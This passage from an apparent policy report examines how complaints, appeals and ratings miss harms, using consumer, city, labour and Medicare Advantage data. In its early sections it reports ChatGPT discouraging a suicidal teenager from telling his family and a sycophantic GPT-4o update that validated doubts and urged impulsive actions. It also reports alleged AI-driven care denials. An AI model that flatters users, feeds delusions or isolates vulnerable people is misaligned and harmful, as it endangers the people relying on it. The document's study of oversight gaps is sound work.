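In the Cheng experiments, the other person in each conflict also had a stake in the outcome. A friend who never gets an apology has no reason to blame a chatbot and no conversation to rate. The problem is starker for fabricated sexual images. The user gets the image he requested, and the woman it depicts may not know it exists. If she finds it, she may not be able to tell which system produced it, and a thumbs-down button inside the product doesn't help her.

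Other people are the direct targets of a system's output but cannot be expected to challenge it. A young child may not know what a normal answer looks like. If a patient dies after an insurer's software recommends ending their care, a relative has to learn of the decision and appeal it. People in acute distress may lack the energy to complain and may be too upset to notice a fault. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations.

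The case of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, combines several of these obstacles. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that he began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

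The complaint came four months after his death, from people who had taken no part in the conversations. OpenAI was also unlikely to notice the danger itself at the time, because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### Why users caught the April 2025 ChatGPT update

Users did quickly expose one fault of this kind by complaining on social media. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring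 an earlier version.

OpenAI's update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in training, so the model learned partly from what users liked. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Users in the test liked the update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were also more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and released the update on the basis of the A/B results.

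The same product therefore passed a test based on ratings but failed within days once people could object in public. One reason may be that the two methods weighted people differently. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, so mild approval from most users can outweigh alarm from a few. On social media, a few people could post an absurd reply in full and explain what was wrong with it. For example, when one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".

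Dai and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why the fault was visible. It seemed to affect all users, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and it was easy to demonstrate in a funny or infuriating post. Likes and reposts then gave a rough count of how many people agreed. The change was also sudden, so users could compare the new replies with those of the week before, a comparison that a rejected job applicant cannot make.

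Many of the people who complained were probably not those at greatest risk. Whoever asked about the cereal cafe was testing the model and recognised the flattery. A user who believed it would have seen nothing to report. The complaints worked because the fault was so widespread that sceptical users encountered it too, and their objections protected others who had not noticed it. Complaints would not protect people in this way from a fault that appears only in long, intimate conversations, or only for users who already hold a delusion.

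Slower harms from the same chatbot took much longer to produce a response. Dai and colleagues contrast the update with Reddit threads from around the same time describing severe mental health crises and "spiritual delusions" that developed over weeks of use. They suggest these harms drew a weaker reaction partly because a rollback could not fix them, and partly because Reddit presents individual stories, which are easier to treat as exceptions.

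The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. That month, Altman and other leaders had received a warning in the form of a flood of emails from delighted people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI did not introduce a less validating default model until August. The reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Those cases do not establish how common such crises were or how far the chatbot caused them. OpenAI later used a sample of conversations to estimate how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

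## Who complains and who stays silent: consumers, residents and workers

The people who complained about ChatGPT's April 2025 update were probably not those most at risk from it. It is easier to check who complains in older complaint systems, because researchers can sometimes count both the people harmed and those who reported the harm. Nearly all of this evidence comes from consumer protection, city services and workplaces, so any conclusions about AI are inferences.

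Disadvantaged groups do not always complain less. In the United States, for example, residents of heavily Black neighbourhoods file more complaints per person with consumer agencies than residents of other neighbourhoods do, but fraud victims there are less likely to complain than victims elsewhere.

### Complaints by neighbourhood

Consumer Sentinel, a database for law enforcement, pools consumer complaints from many organisations. The three largest contributors are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees financial companies, and the Better Business Bureaus (BBBs), which are private non-profits. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) analysed 7.1 million of these complaints from 2014 to 2018. Raval, an FTC economist, matched each complainer's zip code to census data, then estimated how the complaint rate varied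 with each characteristic of an area, holding the others constant. The table compares areas at opposite ends of the range for each characteristic.

| Difference in complaint rate | All complaints | FTC | BBBs | CFPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Black residents, compared with 0% | +43% | +14% | +63% | +273% |
| 100% Hispanic residents, compared with 0% | −37% | −27% | −45% | +29% |
| 100% college graduates, compared with 0% | +55% | +68% | +45% | +254% |
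| Median income of $130,000, compared with $20,000 | +28% | +18% | +51% | +73% |
| Median age of 55, compared with 25 | +50% | +68% | +23% | +83% |
| 100% urban, compared with 0% | +15% | +11% | +26% | +41% |

Few places are this extreme. Half of Americans live in zip codes where less than 5% of residents are Black. An area that was half Black had a complaint rate 22% higher than an area with no Black residents. Complaint rates rose with income only up to about $70,000, so middle-class areas complained more than poor ones and at least as much as rich ones.

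The results also depend on which organisation's complaints one reads. The difference between heavily Black and other areas is small in the FTC's data and very large in the CFPB's. Subject matter explains part of this, because almost all CFPB complaints concern finance, and residents of heavily Black areas complain more about finance to all three organisations. But even among finance complaints, the difference was 100% at the FTC and 276% at the CFPB.

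Areas full of graduates complained to the CFPB more than three times as often as areas with no graduates. The two kinds of area complained about finance to the FTC and the BBBs at roughly the same rate, so the CFPB's subject matter does not explain the gap. The CFPB opened only in 2011, and graduates may have heard of it sooner.

The bureau's own reports show a similar pattern by race. In 2021 the CFPB announced that people in the counties with the highest share of minority residents complained at over four times the rate of people in the counties with the lowest. *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (CFPB, 2021) later compared census tracts, which are typically smaller than zip codes, over 2018 to 2020. Tracts where over 95% of residents were Black had about twice the complaint rate of tracts where about 5% were. Tracts that were 95% Hispanic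 had about half the rate of those with the fewest Hispanic residents.

The last figure seems to contradict Raval, who found that Hispanic areas complain slightly more to the CFPB. The results probably differ because Raval controlled for income, education and age, and the CFPB did not. An overseer who wants to know which neighbourhoods rarely complain needs the CFPB's unadjusted comparison, even if education or age explains the low complaint rates better than ethnicity does.

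In the tract data, complaint rates were higher in poor and rich tracts than in middle-income ones. About 1.3 people per 1,000 complained in tracts whose median income was 40% of the median for the surrounding area, 1.0 in tracts at the median, and 1.2 in tracts at twice the median. People in poorer tracts complained more often about credit reports and debt collection, while people in richer tracts complained more often about applying for loans or about loans they were repaying normally.

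### Why neighbourhood rates are hard to interpret

Comparisons between neighbourhoods can reverse depending on whether complaints are counted per resident or per mortgage. The CFPB found more than twice as many complaints about new loans per resident in the whitest tracts as in the tracts with the largest Black share. The earlier *Skeletons in the Database* (Ayres, Lingwall and Steinway, 2014) counted mortgage complaints per mortgage and found higher rates in zip codes with more Black, Hispanic and older residents, and with more high school and college graduates. The studies cover different years and somewhat different complaints, but their results would be compatible even without those differences, because a neighbourhood where few people get mortgages will produce few mortgage complaints per resident, however badly lenders treat the few who do. Complaints per resident would likewise make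 an AI system that screens loan applications look harmless in any district where hardly anyone applied.

Counting complaints instead of people can also mislead. In 2020 the average person who complained to the CFPB about a credit report filed about three complaints, often because several companies were involved, while people with a problem over a new loan usually filed one. A raw count would have inflated the figures for poorer tracts, where complaints about credit reports dominate. The CFPB's tract study avoids this by counting each person once a year for each type of problem.

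Even a carefully built complaint rate combines the rate of harm with the rate of reporting. One possible explanation the CFPB offers for the high rate in Black neighbourhoods is that neighbours tell each other about the complaint process, which would mean more reporting. Raval raises the possibility that worse businesses serve these neighbourhoods, which would mean more harm. Both could be true, and either could produce the same complaint rate.

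Neighbourhood data also cannot show which residents complain. Suppose one zip code is 10% Black and produces 2 complaints per 1,000 residents, while another is 60% Black and produces 3. Black residents might complain more than white residents. But the figures would be identical if Black residents complained at a rate of 2 per 1,000 in both places, while white residents complained at 2 per 1,000 in the first and 4.5 in the second (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3). In that case, something in the second area, such as a rogue lender or an active advice centre, would be raising complaints only among white residents.

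### Comparing complainers with victims

With a list of the people harmed, researchers can separate the rate of harm from the rate of complaint. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) uses such lists from nine completed fraud cases, where the companies' customer records identified the victims. The cases ranged from 1,801 to 12.3 million victims. Dividing complaints by victims gives an approximate reporting rate.

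With other characteristics held constant, the ratio of complaints to victims was 61% lower in an entirely Black zip code than in one with no Black residents, and 43% lower in an entirely Hispanic zip code than in one with no Hispanic residents. The estimated ratio was lower for Black areas in all nine cases, and the difference was statistically significant in six. For Hispanic areas, it was lower in seven cases, and the difference was significant in five. Differences by education were small, and Raval could not rule out that they were zero.

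One of the cases involved Ideal Financial, which bought data from people's payday loan applications and charged them without providing any service. In majority-Black zip codes, the rate of victims was 162% above the national average, but the rate of complaints was only 82% above it. Complaint data would have correctly identified these areas as harder hit but understated the disparity.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate how common fraud is from the complaint rates in the larger study. For fraud alone, entirely Black areas filed only 7% more complaints per person than areas with no Black residents. If victims there complain at 39% of the rate of victims elsewhere, fraud must be about 2.7 times as common (1.07/0.39). Raval adjusted the figures for each zip code and estimated 2.6 times. Entirely Hispanic areas filed 47% fewer fraud complaints than areas with no Hispanic residents, but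 after the adjustment their estimated rate of fraud was slightly higher.

These estimates assume that the nine cases are typical of fraud, which is doubtful in one respect. Raval included a company only if it had drawn at least 150 complaints and the authorities had taken action against it. The study therefore leaves out frauds that almost nobody reported, and measures who stays silent about frauds that other people reported.

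Surveys can reach individual victims directly. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) combined FTC-sponsored surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, the victim complained to someone other than family and friends. Most of these complaints went to people involved in the sale, with 30% of victims complaining to the seller or manufacturer and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

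Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. Among victims billed for something they never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody. Fewer than 20% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair did so, perhaps because many could not tell that the repair was worthless. Fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau, compared with around 20% of those who paid for fraudulent debt relief. Many AI harms resemble the computer repair and the weight-loss product, since the person affected cannot easily judge whether the decision or advice was good.

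Anderson found that more educated victims were more likely to complain. Latinos were less likely to, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups as a whole were not statistically significant, whereas Raval found a large effect for Black areas. However, Anderson's 45% includes people who only called the seller, while Raval counted complaints that reached Consumer Sentinel. With only about one victim in 20 going to an authority, a survey may also include too few such people to reveal a gap between groups. And Raval's finding is about places, so it could partly reflect how people of all races in heavily Black areas behave. Fraud victims in those areas seem less likely to appear in official complaint records, but the evidence that individual Black victims are less likely to complain is weaker.

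### Residents and the city

New York's 311 helpline, which the State Comptroller's auditors called in their tests, receives over three million reports a year. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studied 223,416 requests about street trees made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. It used repeat reports of the same incident to estimate how long a problem exists before anyone reports it.

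Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as quickly as others, with downtown Manhattan at the fast end and parts of Queens at the slow end. Averaged over whole boroughs, the gap was about twofold. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less visible problems, such as roots damaging a sewer or pavement, it took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens.

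Residents reported faster in areas with more graduates, higher incomes and more white residents, but each association was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in a neighbourhood's white share went with a reporting rate about 6% higher. The same increase in the Black share went with a rate about 4% lower, and in the Hispanic share with a rate about 3% higher. Residents of Hispanic areas, who filed unusually few complaints in the consumer data, were therefore slightly quicker than average to report a dangerous tree. Population density had one of the strongest associations with faster reporting, presumably because more people walk past each tree in dense areas.

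Liu and colleagues applied the same method to over 900,000 reports to Chicago's transport and water departments and again found large differences between neighbourhoods. Density and the Black share of the population had associations in the same direction as in New York, but some other characteristics did not. They also mention evidence from India that marginalised communities tend to rely on formal channels such as complaint systems because dominant groups can get what they need informally, so a formal complaint can be a sign that someone lacks a better option.

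In New York, both late reports and slow responses by the city delayed repairs. The city resolved the most dangerous incidents within two days of their start in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such incidents quickly but the city was slow to fix them, so encouraging reporting would have helped Queens more than the Bronx.

Anyone who passes a dangerous branch can report it, so an area needs only one willing resident. But when a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, she is usually the only person outside the company who could complain. Liu and colleagues note a related limit of their own method, which works for potholes but not easily for private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. Differences in how readily groups complain may therefore matter more for AI decisions than for trees.

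### Workers and the fear of retaliation

Labour inspectorates depend on complaints because they have too few inspectors. The Los Angeles Times (2025) cited an estimate by the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, that California's inspectors would need more than 200 years to visit every workplace in the state. A former head of the state's safety agency told the newspaper that the system has to rely on workers coming forward.

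Complaint-driven inspection would work well if workers complained most where conditions were worst. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* tests this for two federal laws, one on wages and hours, the other on safety. Complaint rates varied widely between industries, but employers' compliance explained relatively little of the variation. Inspectors who follow complaints are therefore likely to miss some of the industries with the most violations.

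In a survey of shop and restaurant workers, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*) found that 38% had experienced a violation of labour standards and 31% a serious one involving the minimum wage, overtime or unpaid time. Of the workers with violations, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. At these rates, out of every 1,000 workers, about 380 experience a violation, about 100 complain to somebody and about five go to the government.

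An older survey of low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York found a similar split. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, reports that 95.5% of the workers who complained about conditions did so orally to a supervisor or employer (NELP, 2015). Such complaints may leave no written record, and an overseer who relied on official files would have missed almost everyone who complained, as well as everyone who kept quiet.

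Weil and colleagues attribute the gap between violations and complaints to workers' fear of retaliation. They also found that unionised workers were eight times as likely to complain to the government. Unionised workplaces may differ in other ways, so unions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a union can protect workers who complain, and it knows which agency to approach, much as interest groups do in the "fire alarm" account of Congress.

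Immigrant workers may risk more than their jobs by complaining. Grittner and Johnson (2020) compared complaints to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) with workplace hazards. On average, more hazardous workplaces produced more complaints, which supports the case for relying on complaints. But among workplaces with larger shares of Hispanic workers, the more hazardous ones produced fewer complaints.

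Differences in reporting usually lead to underestimates of the harm in places where people complain less, but an inspector who follows complaints is still more likely to visit a dangerous workplace than a safe one. It is worse when dangerous workplaces produce fewer complaints than safe ones, because the inspector would then do better to choose at random.

*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) found that after US counties joined Secure Communities, an immigration enforcement programme, complaints to safety regulators fell substantially at workplaces with Hispanic workers, and injuries rose. The best-fitting explanation was that employers put less effort into safety once their workers became less willing to complain.

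The finding suggests that the harm rate can depend on the reporting rate. These employers seem to have behaved worse when they stopped expecting complaints, which fits McCubbins and Schwartz's argument that officials behave better when they expect an alarm. A regulator that counted only complaints would have seen an apparent improvement while more workers were getting hurt.

None of the complaints in these studies were about software. But an employee who thinks a scheduling or monitoring system treats her unfairly would have to complain about a tool her employer chose, and she has the same reasons to worry about how the employer will react.

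### Why people stay silent

Consumers who have finished dealing with a company have less reason to fear retaliation, but a complaint still takes time. In Raval's nine fraud cases, victims who lost roughly $30 to $110 filed between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. In the three cases where the average loss was $2,000 or more, victims filed between 28 and 144 per 1,000. People evidently complain more when they have more to recover, although victims of a large fraud are also more likely to notice it. A system that does a little damage to each of a million people could therefore attract fewer complaints than one that seriously harms a few thousand.

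The FTC unintentionally tested how much the effort of filing a complaint matters when it replaced its online complaint form in October 2020. The new form cut the process from seven steps to two and made the categories easier to understand. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, compared complaints just before and after the change. Completed online complaints rose by 28%. The number of site visitors did not change, so the whole increase came from people who would previously have started a complaint and given up.

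The new form did not close the racial gaps. Inferring race from names, Grosz and Raval estimated that complaints rose by 31% among white consumers, 34% among Asian, 27% among Black and 24% among Latino consumers. Complaints did increase somewhat more in zip codes where fraud victims had been less likely to complain, and the text became shorter and simpler, which suggests that the form brought in some less confident writers. But an easier form, like the free advice service in the earlier example, helps only at a late stage.

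Some victims may stay silent because they don't know where to complain, and the large number who tell only the seller seems to support this. Raval tested whether it explains the racial gaps. People who have lost thousands of dollars almost certainly know it and have good reason to find out whom to tell, so a gap caused by ignorance should be smaller in cases with large losses. For Black areas the gap was larger, at 80% compared with 52% in cases with small losses, so Raval rejected the explanation. But for Hispanic areas it fell from 76% in the small cases to 47% in the large ones, as one would expect if ignorance explained part of it.

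Raval also found little support for language barriers or fear of immigration enforcement as explanations. If either were right, the gap for Hispanic areas should have been larger where more residents were born abroad or spoke a language other than English, but it was smaller. This seems to conflict with Grittner and Johnson's evidence that immigration enforcement deterred Hispanic workers from complaining. A likely reason is that the complaints differ. A distant company that sold a worthless diet pill has no power over the buyer, but an employer may know a worker's immigration status and can threaten to use it. The woman whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed, a Mexican immigrant who had lived in the United States for nearly three decades, had no complaints about her own job. But if bosses at a workplace made such threats, she said, "Obviously, nobody would report anything."

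Some people expect a complaint to achieve nothing. The FTC's old website told visitors at the start that it could not resolve individual complaints, and in usability tests many people concluded that the form was a waste of time. The new version tells people their report will help protect their community. Since the FTC changed the message and shortened the form on the same day, it is unclear how much of the 28% increase came from each change.

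Raval thinks that a broader lack of trust accounts for much of the racial gap. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 39% of white respondents agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Distrust of government does not fit the data, because Black and Hispanic respondents trusted government officials at least as much as white respondents did, and the gap in complaints was similar at the BBBs, which are private. Reporting a fraud mostly benefits strangers, so people who feel excluded from society may see less point in it. Raval acknowledges that the evidence for this explanation is limited. The comparison uses national attitudes and local complaint counts, without interviews with victims who did not complain.

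People stay silent for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Shorter forms reduce the effort of complaining, and clear signposting helps people who do not know where to complain. These measures do little for a worker who fears dismissal. She needs anonymity or someone else to complain on her behalf.

### AI help with writing complaints

A chatbot can reduce several of these obstacles by explaining which agency to approach, translating, and turning an angry account into a formal letter. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes one designed for this purpose in India. The National Consumer Helpline there registered about 108,000 complaints a month in the 2023–24 financial year, and people often have complaints rejected because they chose the wrong jurisdiction or did not meet a legal requirement. The researchers evaluated the quality of the chatbot's conversations, but not whether it would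 reach people who otherwise stay silent.

Many Americans already use general chatbots to write complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the text in 687,241 complaints to the CFPB came from AI. The method gave a false estimate of about 1.5% for complaints written before ChatGPT's release. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Growth may have slowed in the second year because use had levelled off, or because newer models wrote text that was harder to detect.

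People in less educated areas used AI slightly more in their complaints. In the third quarter of 2024, AI accounted for 19.9% of complaint text in areas with a below-median share of graduates for their state, and 17.4% elsewhere. The difference persisted within highly urban areas, at 21.4% compared with 17.8%. New technology usually spreads first among the better educated, so Liang and colleagues suggest that these tools may have an equalising effect. The gap between highly urban areas and the rest was larger, at 18.2% compared with 10.9%.

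If nobody would have filed the AI-assisted complaints without AI, AI raised the number of complaints by about 25% in less educated areas (0.199/0.801) and 21% in more educated ones (0.174/0.826). Less educated areas would have gained only about 3% relative to the others. On the same assumption, complaints rose by 22% in highly urban areas and 12% elsewhere, so urban areas, which already complained more, would have gained a further 9% relative to the rest. The true effects are probably smaller, because many people who used AI would have complained anyway and used it only to improve the wording.

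The estimates are also for areas rather than individuals, so they cannot show that the people using AI were less educated. A graduate in a poor district may be more likely than her neighbours to ask a chatbot for help.

Later research has concentrated on the complaints themselves. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites work by Sang and Bae, who found that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT and that the language of these complaints differs measurably from that of others. Like Liang and colleagues, they studied complaints that people had filed, which cannot show whether AI has made fewer people stay silent, but customer lists like those Raval used could. If chatbots are leading more people in heavily Black and Hispanic areas to complain, the ratio of complaints to victims in frauds committed since 2023 should have risen faster there than elsewhere.

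## Health insurance denials that nobody appeals

In the fraud cases, customer records let researchers compare the people who complained with everyone who was harmed. US health insurance allows a similar comparison for decisions about medical care. Insurers report how many requests they deny and how many of those denials people appeal. Federal inspectors have also checked a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed. AI influences some of these decisions, but the counts do not separate the denials it influenced from the rest.

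### Prior authorization and where AI enters it

Most of the figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays insurers a fixed amount per person, so they keep more money if they pay for less care. Insurers must cover the same services as traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, but they can require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a service before the patient receives it.

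A doctor or hospital sends the insurer a request with medical records, and the insurer's staff decide whether the service is medically necessary and meets the coverage rules. If they deny the request, the patient can go without the service, pay for it or appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer.

Insurers can use AI at several points in this process. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report based on internal documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, describes software for three tasks: approving some requests automatically, directing reviewers to relevant records, and predicting how much care a patient will need. When UnitedHealthcare tested an automatic-approval model in 2021, reviews became faster and denials more frequent. According to the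 company's minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviews had missed. The insurers told the subcommittee that only human reviewers could issue final denials.

The best-known prediction tool, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages care after hospital stays for several insurers. Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. For one patient in the Senate report, a naviHealth document projected 16.6 days in a nursing facility. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

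The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

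A judge has let part of the case proceed. The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's). The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents but has not decided whether the software replaced clinicians' judgment. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

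### What is not known about AI's part

The lawsuit is mostly about an insurer's decisions to stop paying for stays that have already begun, while the best recent figures cover decisions on whether to approve admission. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that nH Predict did not make prior authorization decisions about admissions, but the subcommittee cited media reports that it influenced them.

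Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission to them in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The timing makes naviHealth a plausible cause of the increase, but naviHealth introduced its own procedures and staff instructions as well as an algorithm, and the denial rate alone does not show how much each contributed.

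Later inquiries have not settled the matter either. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) was still asking UnitedHealthcare which AI tools it used to evaluate patients' care, and what it did to stop them unduly influencing clinicians. The denial figures below therefore describe a process that uses AI to an unknown extent. They are direct evidence about appeals, but any conclusion about AI decisions is an inference.

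### How many denials people appeal

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million of the nearly 53 million prior authorization requests they decided in 2024, or 7.7%, in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. People appealed 11.5% of those denials, or about 470,000, and 80.7% of the appeals, or about 380,000, succeeded at least in part. Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million or so denials.

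In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published two reports on care after hospital stays, covering requests that 19 insurers processed in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes the main results.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
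|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that the contractor naviHealth processed half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. It denied 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. When people appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97% of them.

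Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and overturned its denial in 99.7% of them. The overall rate was 95%, so the other insurers must also have overturned most of their appealed denials, about 92%.

### What an overturn rate can prove

An overturn rate of 95% invites the conclusion that 95% of denials were wrong, but it covers only the 18% that people appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong is:

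(share appealed × share of appealed denials that were wrong) + (share not appealed × share of unappealed denials that were wrong)

Suppose for now that every denial reversed on appeal was wrong and every denial upheld was right. For skilled nursing facilities, 18% of denials were appealed and 95% of those were reversed, so at least 17.1% of all denials were wrong. If the 82% that nobody appealed were all wrong too, the total would be 99.1%. The appeals data are compatible with any figure in that range.

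| Denials | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 13.0% | 77.0% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| All prior authorization, 2024 | 9.3% | 97.8% |

These ranges are wide because so few people appeal. As with complaint counts, more years of the same data would not narrow them.

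Overturn rates can also mislead an overseer about where to look first. The rate is by far the highest for skilled nursing facilities, where insurers deny 120 of every 1,000 requests, receive about 22 appeals and overturn about 21 denials. For long-term care hospitals, where people appeal denials twice as often, insurers deny 650 of every 1,000 requests, receive 234 appeals and overturn 84 denials. On the same assumption about reversals, a request for a long-term care hospital is at least four times as likely to end in a denial that proves wrong on appeal.

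The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of those who appealed won. Potter notes that the widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from these appeals. By the same arithmetic, if both figures are correct, at least 0.18% of the denials were wrong. The tool's real error rate could be very high, but appeals from 0.2% of patients cannot establish that.

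### When a reversal does not mean that the denial was wrong

Even the lower limit of 17.1% depends on the assumption that insurers reverse a denial only if it was wrong. If a doctor leaves out a test result and supplies it on appeal, the insurer may reverse a denial that was reasonable given the original file. AHIP, the insurers' association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors. The patient in such a case still needed the care and still got it late, but the remedy would be a better request form rather than a better judgment of medical need.

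Insurers may also reverse denials to avoid outside review. KFF points out that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to grant those it receives. If it upholds a denial and the independent reviewer disagrees, that counts against its official quality rating.

HHS OIG has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may examine their denials more closely on appeal because any denial they uphold automatically goes to an outside reviewer. Differences between insurance programmes fit this explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal insurance marketplace. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace do not have automatic outside review.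 The 67% covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so it does not show that the overturn rate fell from 80.7% in 2024.

Outside review alone cannot explain the 95% overturn rate for skilled nursing facilities, because the same rule applies to long-term care hospitals, where insurers overturned only 36%. Cost may account for part of the difference. In traditional Medicare, an average stay costs about $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, so overturning a denial is much cheaper for a nursing stay. The initial reviews of nursing requests may also have been worse. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had been denied necessary care, and recommended that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates the insurers, act on any breakdowns in the initial reviews. But HHS OIG acknowledged that its data could not show whether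 a particular denial was inappropriate.

### What a random sample of denials found

An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), examined the denials themselves. Inspectors listed every denial that 15 of the largest insurers issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. They divided the insurers into three groups and randomly selected a total of 250 prior authorization denials from within those groups, of which 247 were eligible. They selected denials regardless of whether anyone had appealed.

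The inspectors took relatively few cases from the insurers with the most denials, to avoid overburdening them with requests for files. They then weighted the cases so that the smaller insurers would not count for too much. Each case from the two largest insurers represented about 104 denials, and each case from the nine smallest represented about 21.

Experts in Medicare's coverage rules read each file and passed cases that depended on medical need to a physician. If the physician thought the service unnecessary, the inspectors accepted the denial. If the physician thought it necessary, the inspectors counted the request as medically necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed. The method may have missed some wrong denials because one physician's judgment was enough to confirm a denial.

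The inspectors estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). That amounts to 1,631 denials in one week, or nearly 85,000 in a year if every week were the same. In one case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the previous five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians judged that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

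Insurers could dispute some of these findings. CMS allowed them to use additional clinical criteria that did not contradict Medicare's rules, and its guidance was too vague for the inspectors to tell whether CMS would have considered every denial based on such criteria improper. The 13.3% is therefore the share of denied requests that traditional Medicare would probably have approved, and some of those denials may not have broken the rules.

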